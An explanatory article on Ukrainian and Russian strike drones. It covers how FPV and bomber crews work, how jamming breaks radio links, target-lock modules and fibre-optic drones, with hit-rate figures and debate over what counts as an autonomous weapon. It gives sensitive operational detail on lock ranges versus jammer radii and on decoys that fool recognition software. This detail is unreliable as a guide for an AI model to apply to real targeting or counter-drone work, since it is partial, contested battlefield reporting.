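# Target-Lock Drones and One-Operator Multi-Drone Strikes in the Russia–Ukraine War

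## How strike drones are flown, and the terms used to describe their control

Small armed drones are among the main weapons of the Russia–Ukraine war. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using the drone's onboard camera and usually crashes into the target. Bomber drones are larger, reusable multirotor aircraft that drop munitions and return to reload. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025.

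Two changes have since reduced what the pilot does. From 2024, both armies fitted some strike drones with modules that lock onto a target and finish the attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. Jamming is radio noise that disrupts a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite navigation. In 2025, Ukrainian units reportedly began using one operator to strike with several coordinated drones, with software from the company Swarmer. Most of the evidence for both changes comes from makers, soldiers and officials, who use words like "autonomous" and "swarm" loosely. To judge their claims, it helps to know what a crew does without such software.

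### An ordinary FPV strike

An FPV strike usually begins with someone other than the pilot. Molloy says practically every Ukrainian combat unit now has live video from reconnaissance drones. At a command post near Pokrovsk, described in Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), the duty officer watches 16 to 18 feeds from drone pilots at a time and helps the pilots find Russian units. When a commander wants a target hit, the request goes to a drone crew in a basement or ruined house some kilometres from it. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a section commander in Ukraine's 22nd Mechanized Brigade describes the basic team as a pilot, a spotter and a technician.

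*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas flew its drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on the team for six months. The pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's forward-facing camera. The team's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation, so the pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator (also called a spotter). The navigator could usually see both the FPV drone's video and the video from reconnaissance drones tracking the target. A strike took about 15 minutes from request to impact when everything went well. However, about a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, and crews sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency before take-off.

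The radio link carries steering commands up to the drone and video down to the pilot, who needs both. One of Molloy's interviewees says that with older analogue video, anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch the picture and work out what the drone was about to hit. Newer digital links hop between frequencies and are much harder to intercept.

In the BBC's *Ukraine thrown into war's bleak future as drones open new battlefront*, a reporter beside the pilot watched the end of one such flight near Kharkiv. The drone flew through an open window of a building where the crew believed a Russian soldier was hiding, and the screen turned to static. Static shows only that the signal is lost, so crews need another drone overhead to see the damage. One such drone filmed a second team's hit on an armoured vehicle at about the same time.

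The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. As the drone descends, trees, buildings and folds in the ground come between it and the pilot's antenna, up to 10 kilometres away. Iaroslav Kalinin, head of the electronic-warfare company Infozahyst, calls this limit the "radio horizon" in European Security & Defence's *Beyond the Drone Line* (2025). IISS's *UAVs, ISR, Deterrence and War* (2026) describes how both armies extend it by flying a relay drone high up, in view of both the pilot's antenna and the strike drone. The target's own jammer is also closest in those last seconds. Without a relay, Jajcay's pilots sometimes made the drone climb, pointed it at the target and let inertia carry it the rest of the way, which makes a small target such as a doorway hard to hit.

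Two technologies used repeatedly during the war address this gap. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself over the last stretch to the target. This relies on target lock, in which the drone's software fixes on an object in its camera image and follows it. A fibre-optic drone instead stays under the pilot's control through a thin cable that it unreels as it flies and that radio jamming cannot affect.

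According to Jajcay's statistics, the drone reached the right target and exploded in 43 percent of his team's sorties. In roughly another 10 percent, it hit the target but the warhead failed. Enemy electronic warfare brought down 31 percent, unannounced jamming by the team's own side about 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least as much. These figures come from one team in one hard-fought sector. Hit rate is the share of launched drones that strike their target, so his team's was a little over 50 percent with the duds included and 43 percent without them. If one also counts the missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent. The same six months of flying can therefore yield figures that differ by a factor of two, and anyone comparing hit rates with and without target lock needs to know which missions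 the denominator includes.

### A bomber-drone sortie

A bomber crew works more slowly and can get its aircraft back. According to Molloy, the heavy types carry up to 15 kilograms and have a range of up to 40 kilometres. Ukrainska Pravda's *A night with Baba Yaga* (2025), named after the Russian soldiers' nickname for these drones, is a journalist's first-hand account of a crew of four. The crew has an operator, a navigator, a technician and a sapper, who arms the bombs and hangs them on the drone. The operator does not launch until he sees the sapper standing next to him. The drone then takes off and flies with the help of satellite navigation. One tablet shows the navigator the drone's position on a satellite map, and another shows the operator the camera picture.

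That night's combat targets were houses where a reconnaissance team had found Russian positions the day before. As the drone neared the first house, the operator zoomed out to see the houses and sheds on the edge of the city, and then pressed "Drop". The bomb took off half the roof, a second one failed to finish the job, and the drone came home, where the technician changed its batteries and the sapper loaded it again. On the last run the crew went back to that house. The number of satellites in view fell suddenly, and then, with the target almost in sight, the picture dissolved into snow. The operator dropped the bomb anyway. The video had failed while the drop command still got through, so a person made the decision to release and could not see what was underneath. (The newspaper changed all targets and numbers for security reasons, so the story is evidence of how a crew works and of little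 else.)

Some bomber crews take off without a known target. Pilots near Pokrovsk hovered over fields and farmhouses at night, searching in infrared for body heat, and found a Russian soldier after a short wait. The Kyiv Independent describes a unit called the Peaky Blinders that works without reconnaissance streams and finds its own targets, whereas a standard FPV team strikes targets that others have found. The flight back is also dangerous. In CEPA's *Dragon Drones*, a pilot explains that Russian drones may follow a returning bomber to its crew, so the crew lands it somewhere else and waits. He adds that Ukrainian infantry would rather jam every drone they hear than guess whose it is.

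### The decisions inside a strike

FPV and bomber drone strikes involve the same five decisions: choosing the area, choosing the object within it, choosing the moment to attack, steering, and calling the attack off. In an ordinary FPV strike, commanders choose the area and often the object before take-off; the great majority of Jajcay's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already hit. The pilot still has to recognise the object and steer to it. Choosing the moment is hardly a separate act, because the drone is itself the munition and the pilot can swerve away until the video feed cuts out. The pilot has little time to reconsider, since an FPV drone cannot really hover or linger. A bomber drone's crew chooses the moment by pressing a button to release the bombs. The crew can hover, look again or return with the bombs before release, but nobody can alter the attack afterwards.

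*Guidelines & Key Issues* (2025), non-binding advice to Ukraine's forces from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, divides this work between headquarters and the crew. Headquarters defines the objective, confirms it through two independent sources where feasible, and weighs the expected harm to civilians. The crew makes the final decision on engagement. During the flight, someone must identify the target again and cancel the attack if any doubt arises. The operator released the last bomb of the *Baba Yaga* night without a picture, which fits these guidelines poorly and was not the fault of any software.

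Software on a drone can take over the steering when the radio link fails, but the pilot needs that link to call off the attack. A drone with terminal guidance may therefore become more accurate and harder to stop at the same moment. Sometimes an operator marks only a target zone, an area in which drones look for something to attack, and software may then also choose what to attack. Later sections cover who or what makes each of the five decisions in each kind of strike.

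### Operators and crews

Claims about one person flying many drones mix up two quantities. Span of control is the number of drones one operator directs at the same time. Crew ratio is the number of people needed for a mission divided by the number of drones in it. For an ordinary FPV team the span of control is one and the crew ratio is three. Suppose that new software lets the pilot direct three drones while the navigator and the technician stay at their posts:

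- Span of control: 1 pilot directs 3 drones, so 3.
- Crew ratio: 3 people for 3 drones, so 1.

A mission in which one pilot flies three drones still takes three people, one per drone, compared with nine for three ordinary teams. The crew ratio also depends on which support staff are counted. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), objects to the common statement that Ukraine's drone forces make up less than 5 percent of its military, because drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering support each operator.

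Span of control, the number of drones per operator, can change within a single flight. The *Baba Yaga* crew chatted about anime while their drone was on its way, then all gathered around one tablet for the drop. One operator could probably supervise several bombers in transit but only one at the moment of release. If so, a figure for drones per operator needs a note on which part of the mission it describes.

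### Swarms, autonomy and a missing definition

Multi-drone control means one operator directing several drones through one interface, whether or not the drones coordinate with each other. A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves after launch. Ten drones flying separate routes planned on one screen are under multi-drone control but are not a swarm. Even specialists confuse the two terms. Tollast first describes swarms as the software and hardware that let a single operator control many platforms, then concludes that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" is the better name for current technology and that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

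The standard definition of "autonomous weapon system" is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which uses the term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that follows an object a person has picked out does not meet this definition, because the person selected the target. International negotiators have moved towards similar language. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of a United Nations expert group, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reported that 128 states agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, though one rights group complained that the definition appeared weaker than before.

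Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, found no formal Ukrainian legal or policy definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any unmanned system, or for one with a basic automatic function such as navigation. The military doctrine of January 2024 may have contributed to this loose usage. As Geneva Call quotes it, an unmanned system is one that can perform tasks "autonomously, remotely, or in accordance with a pre-set plan of actions", which covers both hand-flown FPV drones and self-directed ones. Geneva Call's own guidelines define an autonomous unmanned system in terms close to the American ones, but they are only recommendations,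 and they note that Ukraine's forces still lack clear regulations.

This makes press reports hard to interpret. "An autonomous drone destroyed a tank" may mean that a pilot flew the drone by remote control throughout, that the drone found its own way to the area and a pilot took over, that a pilot chose the tank and the software followed it, or that the software chose the tank. Only the last case meets the American definition. Western reporters use "autonomous" just as loosely. The BBC's account from Kharkiv describes the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, as "entirely autonomous once their target has been marked", which describes target lock, because somebody had already marked the target.

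## 2022–2024: jamming, the first target-lock drones and the fibre-optic alternative

Early in the war, armies reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment. By late 2024, cheap FPV drones had led soldiers to use jammers in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to a Reuters report published in The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. A jammer's signal forms a kind of protective dome, and pilots lose control of drones that fly into it.

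### Why the link fails near the target

To jam a drone, a jammer's signal only has to be stronger than the pilot's at the drone's receiver, which depends mostly on distance. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance from its source. If a pilot sits 8 kilometres from a truck carrying a jammer exactly as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the drone receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. One kilometre from the truck, the jammer's signal is 49 times as strong as the pilot's (7 squared), and at 200 metres it is about 1,500 times as strong (39 squared). Real links are harder to jam because many hop between frequencies. But a jammer small enough to ride on a truck can still protect it, because it only needs to overpower the pilot's signal at close range. In spring 2024, The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its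 Way* noted that jammers on targeted vehicles were becoming very common.

A jammer on the target mainly drowns out the steering commands, because the drone receives them near the jammer. The video goes to a receiver beside the pilot, kilometres away, so the pilot may still see the target for a moment after losing the ability to steer. Losing line of sight during the descent is worse because it cuts both signals, even when the target has no jammer. Changing frequency may get past a jammer but does not restore a signal blocked by a hill. Onboard software that finishes the attack helps with both problems, as does a fibre-optic cable.

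In *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025), from Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps, an electronic-warfare officer says the corps' area faces up to 400 FPV attacks a day and that 90 to 95 percent do not reach their targets. That would leave 20 to 40 hits on the busiest days. These are the corps' own figures, and they do not measure jamming alone. The corps credits a centre that combines jamming with air defence, drones and intelligence, and some of the drones would have failed through their own faults.

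### The hit rates of 2024

A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30–50 percent, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots' rates could be as low as 10 percent. The reported remarks include no earlier rate, so the size of the fall is unknown. At these rates, most units need between two and just over three drones per hit on average, and a new pilot could need ten.

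The same official predicted that FPV drones with AI could reach about 80 percent. The sorties that Jakub Jajcay counted suggest that this was optimistic. His team succeeded in 43 percent of sorties and lost about 37 percent to jamming and interference, so it would have reached about 80 percent if every drone lost to radio trouble had hit its target and exploded. Terminal guidance cannot save all of those drones, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot before the target is in view has nothing to lock onto.

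By November 2024 there was little evidence to check the forecast against. Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defence minister, told Reuters that Ukrainian makers offered several dozen AI systems for drones and that the forces were using them in a targeted way in special operations. One maker, NORDA Dynamics, sold software that let the pilot pick a target in the camera image and then flew the drone the rest of the way. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, said the company had sold more than 15,000 units and delivered more than 10,000.

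NORDA's sales of 15,000 drones were less than half a percent of Ukraine's stated capacity of 4 million a year, the figure Reuters compared them with. But the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian use in 2024 at about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, NORDA's deliveries would have covered a month of fighting. Capacity overstates the number of drones that crews flew, and the monthly figure may understate it.

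Vovchuk said that drones using the software had definitely destroyed three tanks and had hit many logistics targets. He said the company could not always confirm a strike visually because of the heavy electronic warfare around high-value targets. Crews most need the software against these targets, so its most useful strikes are also the hardest to check. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that both sides were using the technology on a small scale and that many developers were competing to become the standard supplier. Mass production of modules and figures for their effect came in 2025 and 2026.

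### The first target-lock footage

In March 2024, Serhii Sternenko, an activist and video blogger who raises money for drones, posted footage of a Ukrainian FPV drone said to finish its own attack. The clip, credited to Ukraine's 60th and 63rd Mechanized Brigades, shows the drone flying into a tank at the edge of a tree line in daylight, apparently striking the turret, followed by a second explosion. Sternenko wrote that Russian jamming was active during the flight and that at the final stage the drone "did its job on its own". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* described the footage as showing the drone lock on to the tank, lose its link to jamming, and still hit the target.

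The footage shows an FPV drone hitting a tank, but not whether the link was down, when the pilot stopped steering, or whether any software was following the tank. Another drone filmed the attack from too far away to show any detail of the attacking one. The public had only Sternenko's word for the rest, and he gave neither date nor place. At the time, he was trying to raise 50 million hryvnias (about $1.2 million) to buy more than 1,300 such drones, or roughly $900 each. He conceded that the technology was new and needed improvement.

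The War Zone called the claims "a bit overblown" and pointed out that two different functions could look the same. In the simpler one, an autopilot holds the drone's last course after the link fails, which automates the inertia dive that Jajcay's pilots flew by hand. The more advanced one, true target lock, keeps correcting the course towards the chosen object.

The difference shows only when the target moves. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs about 11 seconds to arrive. Either function may hit a parked truck. But a truck driving across the drone's path at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved about 120 metres, and a drone that holds its last course will miss it. The tank in Sternenko's clip was standing still. So was the target in a second clip he posted and credited to the 46th Airmobile Brigade, which showed a car parked by a roadside.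 Neither clip can therefore settle which function the drones had. Footage that did would have to show the target changing direction after the link failed and the drone turning to follow it.

The American Switchblade, a small guided munition that Ukraine was already using, also switches to a special autopilot for its final run and can hit moving targets. Volunteers were now trying to put similar functions on drones costing under $1,000.

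Russian developers were working on target lock at the same time. On 6 January 2024 the Ukrainian military analyst Serhii Flesh reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV drone that used machine vision and "automatic target acquisition". Sternenko also said in his March post that Russian forces had been testing a similar technology for more than a month. Flesh described the Russian drones as more accurate, less dependent on the pilot and immune to electronic warfare. The last claim is too strong if the drones worked like NORDA's, since the pilot needs a working link until the software has locked on to the target. "Acquisition" is also ambiguous. Literally, it means that the software finds the target by itself, but writers on these drones also use it for following an object that the pilot has marked. The intercepted video would not necessarily show which was happening.

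A Russian Telegram channel later published video intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which shows a lock much more clearly than Sternenko's clips do. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the recording, drawing on an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. Early on, the on-screen display shows several times that the drone has lost the pilot's signal. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the system is waiting for someone to confirm the target. By one minute and two seconds, the drone has locked on and the word "Aim" has changed to "Attacking". The drone then flies to the locked point without further input. A person therefore chose the target and had about six seconds to confirm it.

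According to the same analysis, the pilot had to fly the drone by hand to a position where the lock could work, and if the link failed before then, the mission might fail too. The system also did not let the pilot aim at a weak point, such as a thinly armoured part of a tank or an opening in a bunker, as a good pilot with a working link can. This matters for judging hit rates, because a drone can hit a tank without disabling it.

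### The fibre-optic cable

In the same month as Sternenko's video, Ukrainian forces found a Russian FPV drone carrying a 10-kilometre coil of optical fibre. Armies had long steered anti-tank missiles, such as the American TOW, by wire. Flesh said that someone had proposed fibre-guided drones at a Ukrainian defence ministry hackathon in January 2024, but that nobody had pursued the idea because fibre seemed too fragile.

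United24 Media's *Can Fiber Optic Drones Be Stopped* dates sporadic use of fibre-optic drones to 2022 and active use to 2024, when observers spotted a Russian model called Prince Vandal of Novgorod that August. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, also dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia responded to Ukraine's incursion into its Kursk region. The Kyiv Independent reports that the drones helped Russia recapture the region and wrecked supply routes along the whole front. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, still described his side as "catching up".

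The pilot has a clear picture until impact because jamming, hills and trees cannot block the signal in the cable. This lets the pilot fly low, look into a dugout, aim for a weak point or turn away at the last moment. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, considers close reconnaissance one of the best uses of these drones, since crews can inspect bunkers before striking them. His view is reported in 24 Канал's *Україна знайшла нове застосування для дронів на оптоволокні* ("Ukraine has found a new use for fibre-optic drones"), which relays a 2026 Business Insider report. Both armies also use the drones for ambushes, landing them beside a road or in the grass with the camera on until someone passes. Zhluktenko said some Ukrainian pilots pretend the drone has broken down and attack when a Russian soldier comes near.

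The main drawback of fibre-optic drones is the weight of the spool, which is more than a kilogram according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, Bendett says the spool makes the drones larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down with small arms. A soldier of the 23rd Mechanized Brigade told CEPA that his unit saved the expensive drones for assaults and found their range limited, and a soldier of the Khartiia brigade complained about how long they took to prepare.

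The cable can snag on obstacles and break, leaving the drone out of the pilot's control. Zhluktenko said that some soldiers carry scissors and cut any cable they see, and he did not think fibre-optic drones were very efficient for plain attacks. Chapple reported in *'Smart Barbed Wire'* that by October 2026 Ukraine was using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables. Unlike a jammer, it can break the link between a fibre-optic drone and its pilot, but only where the cable crosses the fence.

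Range was the early complaint about fibre-optic drones and has improved fastest. Most Ukrainian units flew them 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, though some soldiers reported a shortage of drones that worked reliably even at 15 to 20. A Russian drone operator quoted in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026) said that cables had grown from 20 or 30 kilometres in 2025 to 50. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia by November, though this does not show that a drone can carry such a reel and a useful warhead that far.

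### How many drones fly on fibre

Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre range from 15 to 90 percent, and the figures measure different things. In July 2025 Ihor Raikov, the drone chief of the Khartiia brigade, said in NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority* (2025) that fibre-optic drones "probably" flew half of the missions that FPV drones would otherwise fly. His figure covers only one well-equipped National Guard brigade. Six months later, Serhii Melnyk, head of an analytical section at Ukraine's 69th centre, told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the line of contact, with large differences between units. The operator near Kharkiv put the share at 90 percent in May 2026, but only among Russian attack drones in one area. His sample may also be skewed, since jammers stop many radio-controlled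 drones before anyone at the front sees them.

The highest Ukrainian figure is from September 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Taken literally, this would leave only 30 percent for radio-controlled FPV drones and the reconnaissance and bomber drones that every unit flies. The figure seems more likely to be a share of FPV strike drones alone, though the wording is ambiguous. Either way, it covers only the National Guard, which includes the prominent Khartiia and Azov brigades, and should not stand for Ukraine's forces as a whole.

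Deliveries do suggest a steep rise everywhere. Ukraine's former defence minister Denys Shmyhal said in January 2026 that the forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic drones since July 2025, or almost 60,000 a month. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones of all kinds a month on average in 2025, so the deliveries would have covered over a quarter of that. Melnyk's 15 percent is well below this, but drones take time to reach the front and some arrive broken. A crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit's vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to bring up drones that turned out to be defective.

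Deliveries of fibre-optic drones sped up again in 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, state contracts supplied 374,000 of them in all of 2025 and over 92 percent of that number in less than four months of 2026, an average of at least 86,000 a month.

The price of fibre may slow this growth. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* reported that data centre construction had made fibre scarce, that a Ukrainian defence company faced a tenfold price increase, and that Russia had secured 37 million miles (about 60 million kilometres) of cable. That is enough for some three million drones with 20-kilometre spools. Expensive cable makes target-lock software more attractive to Ukrainian units, because it needs no fibre and a drone without a spool can carry a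 heavier warhead.

### What each answer gives up

Once the link to a target-lock drone fails, nobody can watch the drone or call it off. If a civilian car pulls up beside the locked truck in those last seconds, the attack goes ahead. This loss of control is small when the link lasts almost to the target, but it grows with every second the drone flies alone. A module that can lock on from farther away therefore makes the drone harder to jam but lengthens the time in which nobody can intervene.

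With a fibre-optic link, the pilot can still check the target just before impact but must steer by hand for the whole flight. This takes the pilot's full attention, so one pilot still flies only one drone at a time, and the crew ratio stays at three. Target lock alone does not let a pilot fly more drones at once either, but it frees the pilot during the last part of the flight. Software that also handled the route would free the pilot for most of the rest.

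Fibre-optic drones may no longer always need one pilot each. In September 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer 3DTech told РБК-Україна, in *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* ("Few people, imported components"), that its Hydra system controls up to five fibre-optic drones from one console. The company says that units already use Hydra and that it is testing remote operation through Starlink satellites. The pilot does not necessarily fly all five drones at once. The system suits ambushes, in which the pilot can attack with one drone at a time while the others lie in the grass with their cameras on.

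## 2025–2026: target-lock modules in mass production and their effect on hit rates

In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features, according to CSIS. In 2026 factories were fitting one company's target-lock module to tens of thousands of drones every month. Makers justify the extra cost by claiming that drones with a module hit their targets several times as often. Soldiers' accounts vary much more, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test.

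### How a module flies the last stretch

A typical module is a small computer board with a camera, mounted in place of the drone's ordinary front camera. The pilot flies by hand until the target comes into view. The Fourth Law, the Kyiv company that makes the widely used TFL-1 module, demonstrated the target lock to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck, and the software took over. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

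The drone steers by constantly correcting its course. If the truck drifts towards the left edge of the picture, the drone turns left until the truck is back in place. The Kyiv Independent compares the function to autofocus. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use such functions in half an hour to a day, while the basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks.

Simple target-lock modules follow a patch of the picture, whatever it shows, while others recognise kinds of object. DroneXL (2026) reports that The Fourth Law used YOLO, an openly available image-recognition program. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which relays a report by the French newspaper Le Monde, lists three modes for TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting, and an enhanced mode for armoured vehicles.

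Software that recognises objects can correct a pilot's imprecise mark. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had a memory of cars, motorcycles and similar objects. If he set a point while still two or three kilometres from a car, he said, the software would adjust to the car. This helps a pilot with a shaky picture, but it also means that the software determines which object the mark refers to, and it could select the wrong one if two vehicles are close together.

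The pilot keeps some control after the lock, but only while the link lasts. With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a thinly armoured part of a tank. TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, says its Last Mile module lets the pilot abort in mid-flight.

VGI-9 can also help when jamming starts before the target is in view. The pilot can fix the drone's altitude, speed and direction, let it fly through the jammed area, and look for a target on the other side. This works only if the drone can fly out of the jamming. VGI-9 does not help against a jammer mounted on the target unless the pilot has locked on first.

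### Where the lock fails

In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, published in 2025, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, described AI targeting software picking the wrong objects and losing track of targets. He said trees confuse the software in forests, and it can mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. During one operation near Kharkiv, his team sent long-range drones with AI targeting against a concealed vehicle but switched on the AI only after the initial hit. Volkov found the systems most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible.

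Makers and soldiers disagree most about moving targets. Makers advertise locks on vehicles travelling at 60 to 80 kilometres an hour. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Both accounts may be accurate, since a truck on a flat, open road stays in view, but the software has to predict where a truck will reappear after it passes behind a hedge. Other soldiers told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting works best on flat, open ground and struggles in hills and forests.

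Poor light and cheap cameras make all of this worse. Many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video, and fog, rain, snow and darkness remove much of the remaining detail. An engineer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that recognising soldiers on foot with confidence was especially hard without advanced optics. The Fourth Law apparently considers the camera part of its product. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company merged with its sister company, Odd Systems, which makes thermal cameras.

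Both armies also try to deceive the software with inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that its systems can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse software trained to recognise ordinary military vehicles. The stripes probably do little against a simple tracker, since the pilot has already identified the target and a bold pattern may even be easier to follow.

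Recognition software misses targets even when it doesn't have to run on a drone's small computer. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, as saying that the software analysing video in Ukraine's battlefield-management system detects about 70 percent of Russian equipment. He gave no figure for false alarms, which matter more when software is about to steer a warhead.

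Ukrainian operators told CSIS that even when the lock holds, current systems strike only within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone may miss a tank's weakest point.

### Lock range and the jammer's radius

CSIS estimates that the portable jammers protecting valuable Russian equipment have a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from outside that radius can finish the attack despite the jamming. If its software can lock on only from inside the radius, the pilot must first fly it by hand through part of the jammed area, which the jammer is meant to prevent.

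The published distances vary widely and come from different kinds of sources. For TFL-1, Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) gives the company's figure, the final 500 metres. According to DroneXL, the New York Times put it at about 400 yards, or 370 metres. The figures for Last Mile come from TAF's June 2025 announcements, which Kyiv Post and Khomenko and Frolova's *Ukraine to Mass-Produce “Last Mile” Smart Drone System* both reported.

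| System | Distance at lock or takeover | Moving targets | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, 2025 | last 400–500 m | tracked from 400 m | maker's claim; soldier's account of a trial |
| Last Mile, June 2025 | 500 m | from 150 m, up to 60 km/h | maker's claim |
| ZIR, March 2025 | 1 km | up to 64 km/h | company case study in CSIS |
| Ukrainian systems generally, March 2025 | 300 m at first, then about 1 km in combat and 2 km at best | not given | CSIS interviews |
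| Kolibri 10 Advance with TFL-1, July 2026 | 1 km | up to 80 km/h | makers' claim |

By TAF's figures, its Last Mile module can lock onto a parked vehicle from well outside a portable jammer's radius, but onto a moving one only within 150 metres, which is inside that radius. Even if it worked as TAF promised, it would therefore add little against a moving truck with a working jammer.

CSIS's average of one kilometre in combat looks high. Four months after its study appeared, The Fourth Law was still advertising 500 metres, and TAF had just announced the same distance for fixed targets. The difference may arise partly because the study gives the distance at which software recognises a target, and software might recognise a tank well before it can steer to it reliably. The study's interviews also covered products such as ZIR, which picks out targets by itself and comes in versions for larger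 aircraft as well as quadcopters.

The claimed range of TFL-1 doubled between 2025 and 2026. A truck at twice the distance takes up a quarter as much of the image, so doubling the range would require a better camera, more zoom or considerably better software. The companies could well have managed this in a year, but they have not published test results.

### From do-it-yourself kits to factory-built drones

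Target-lock modules nearly failed commercially before they reached mass production. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024 and that interest had dropped sharply by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. He said units set them up badly, saw the guidance fail and stopped buying. Sakharchuk was describing a competitor, but The Strategist also concluded that many manufacturers had rushed out targeting systems and that not all of them worked.

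Fitting the module at the factory removes one source of these failures. ZIR's makers told CSIS that adapting their kit to a drone could take from several weeks to a month. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that on 15 September 2025 The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy announced mass production of the Vyriy-10, a common front-line FPV drone, with TFL-1 as standard equipment. The drone cost $448, which the companies said was about 10 percent more than without the module. Soldiers who flew it would also earn extra points, which units can exchange for drones and other equipment under a state scheme.

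In July 2026 TAF followed with the Kolibri 10 Advance. It uses TFL-1, although TAF had announced its own module a year earlier. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* ("A Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing its link") reported the drone's certification on 20 July. According to DroneXL, units can order it through the state procurement system or buy it with points, and published figures for its range run from 15 to more than 40 kilometres. A person still finds the target and commits the drone to the strike.

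When the Vyriy-10 went into production, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law (TFL), predicted that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026 at the latest. In July 2026, DroneXL, citing The Defender, reported that tens of thousands of drones with TFL modules were leaving assembly lines each month. Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month, so TFL's share would be roughly 5 to 25 percent, and other makers' modules would add to this. Tsvok counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use at the front by August 2026, though not all of them steer drones. Azhnyuk's forecast still looks too optimistic, partly because many units had chosen fibre-optic drones instead.

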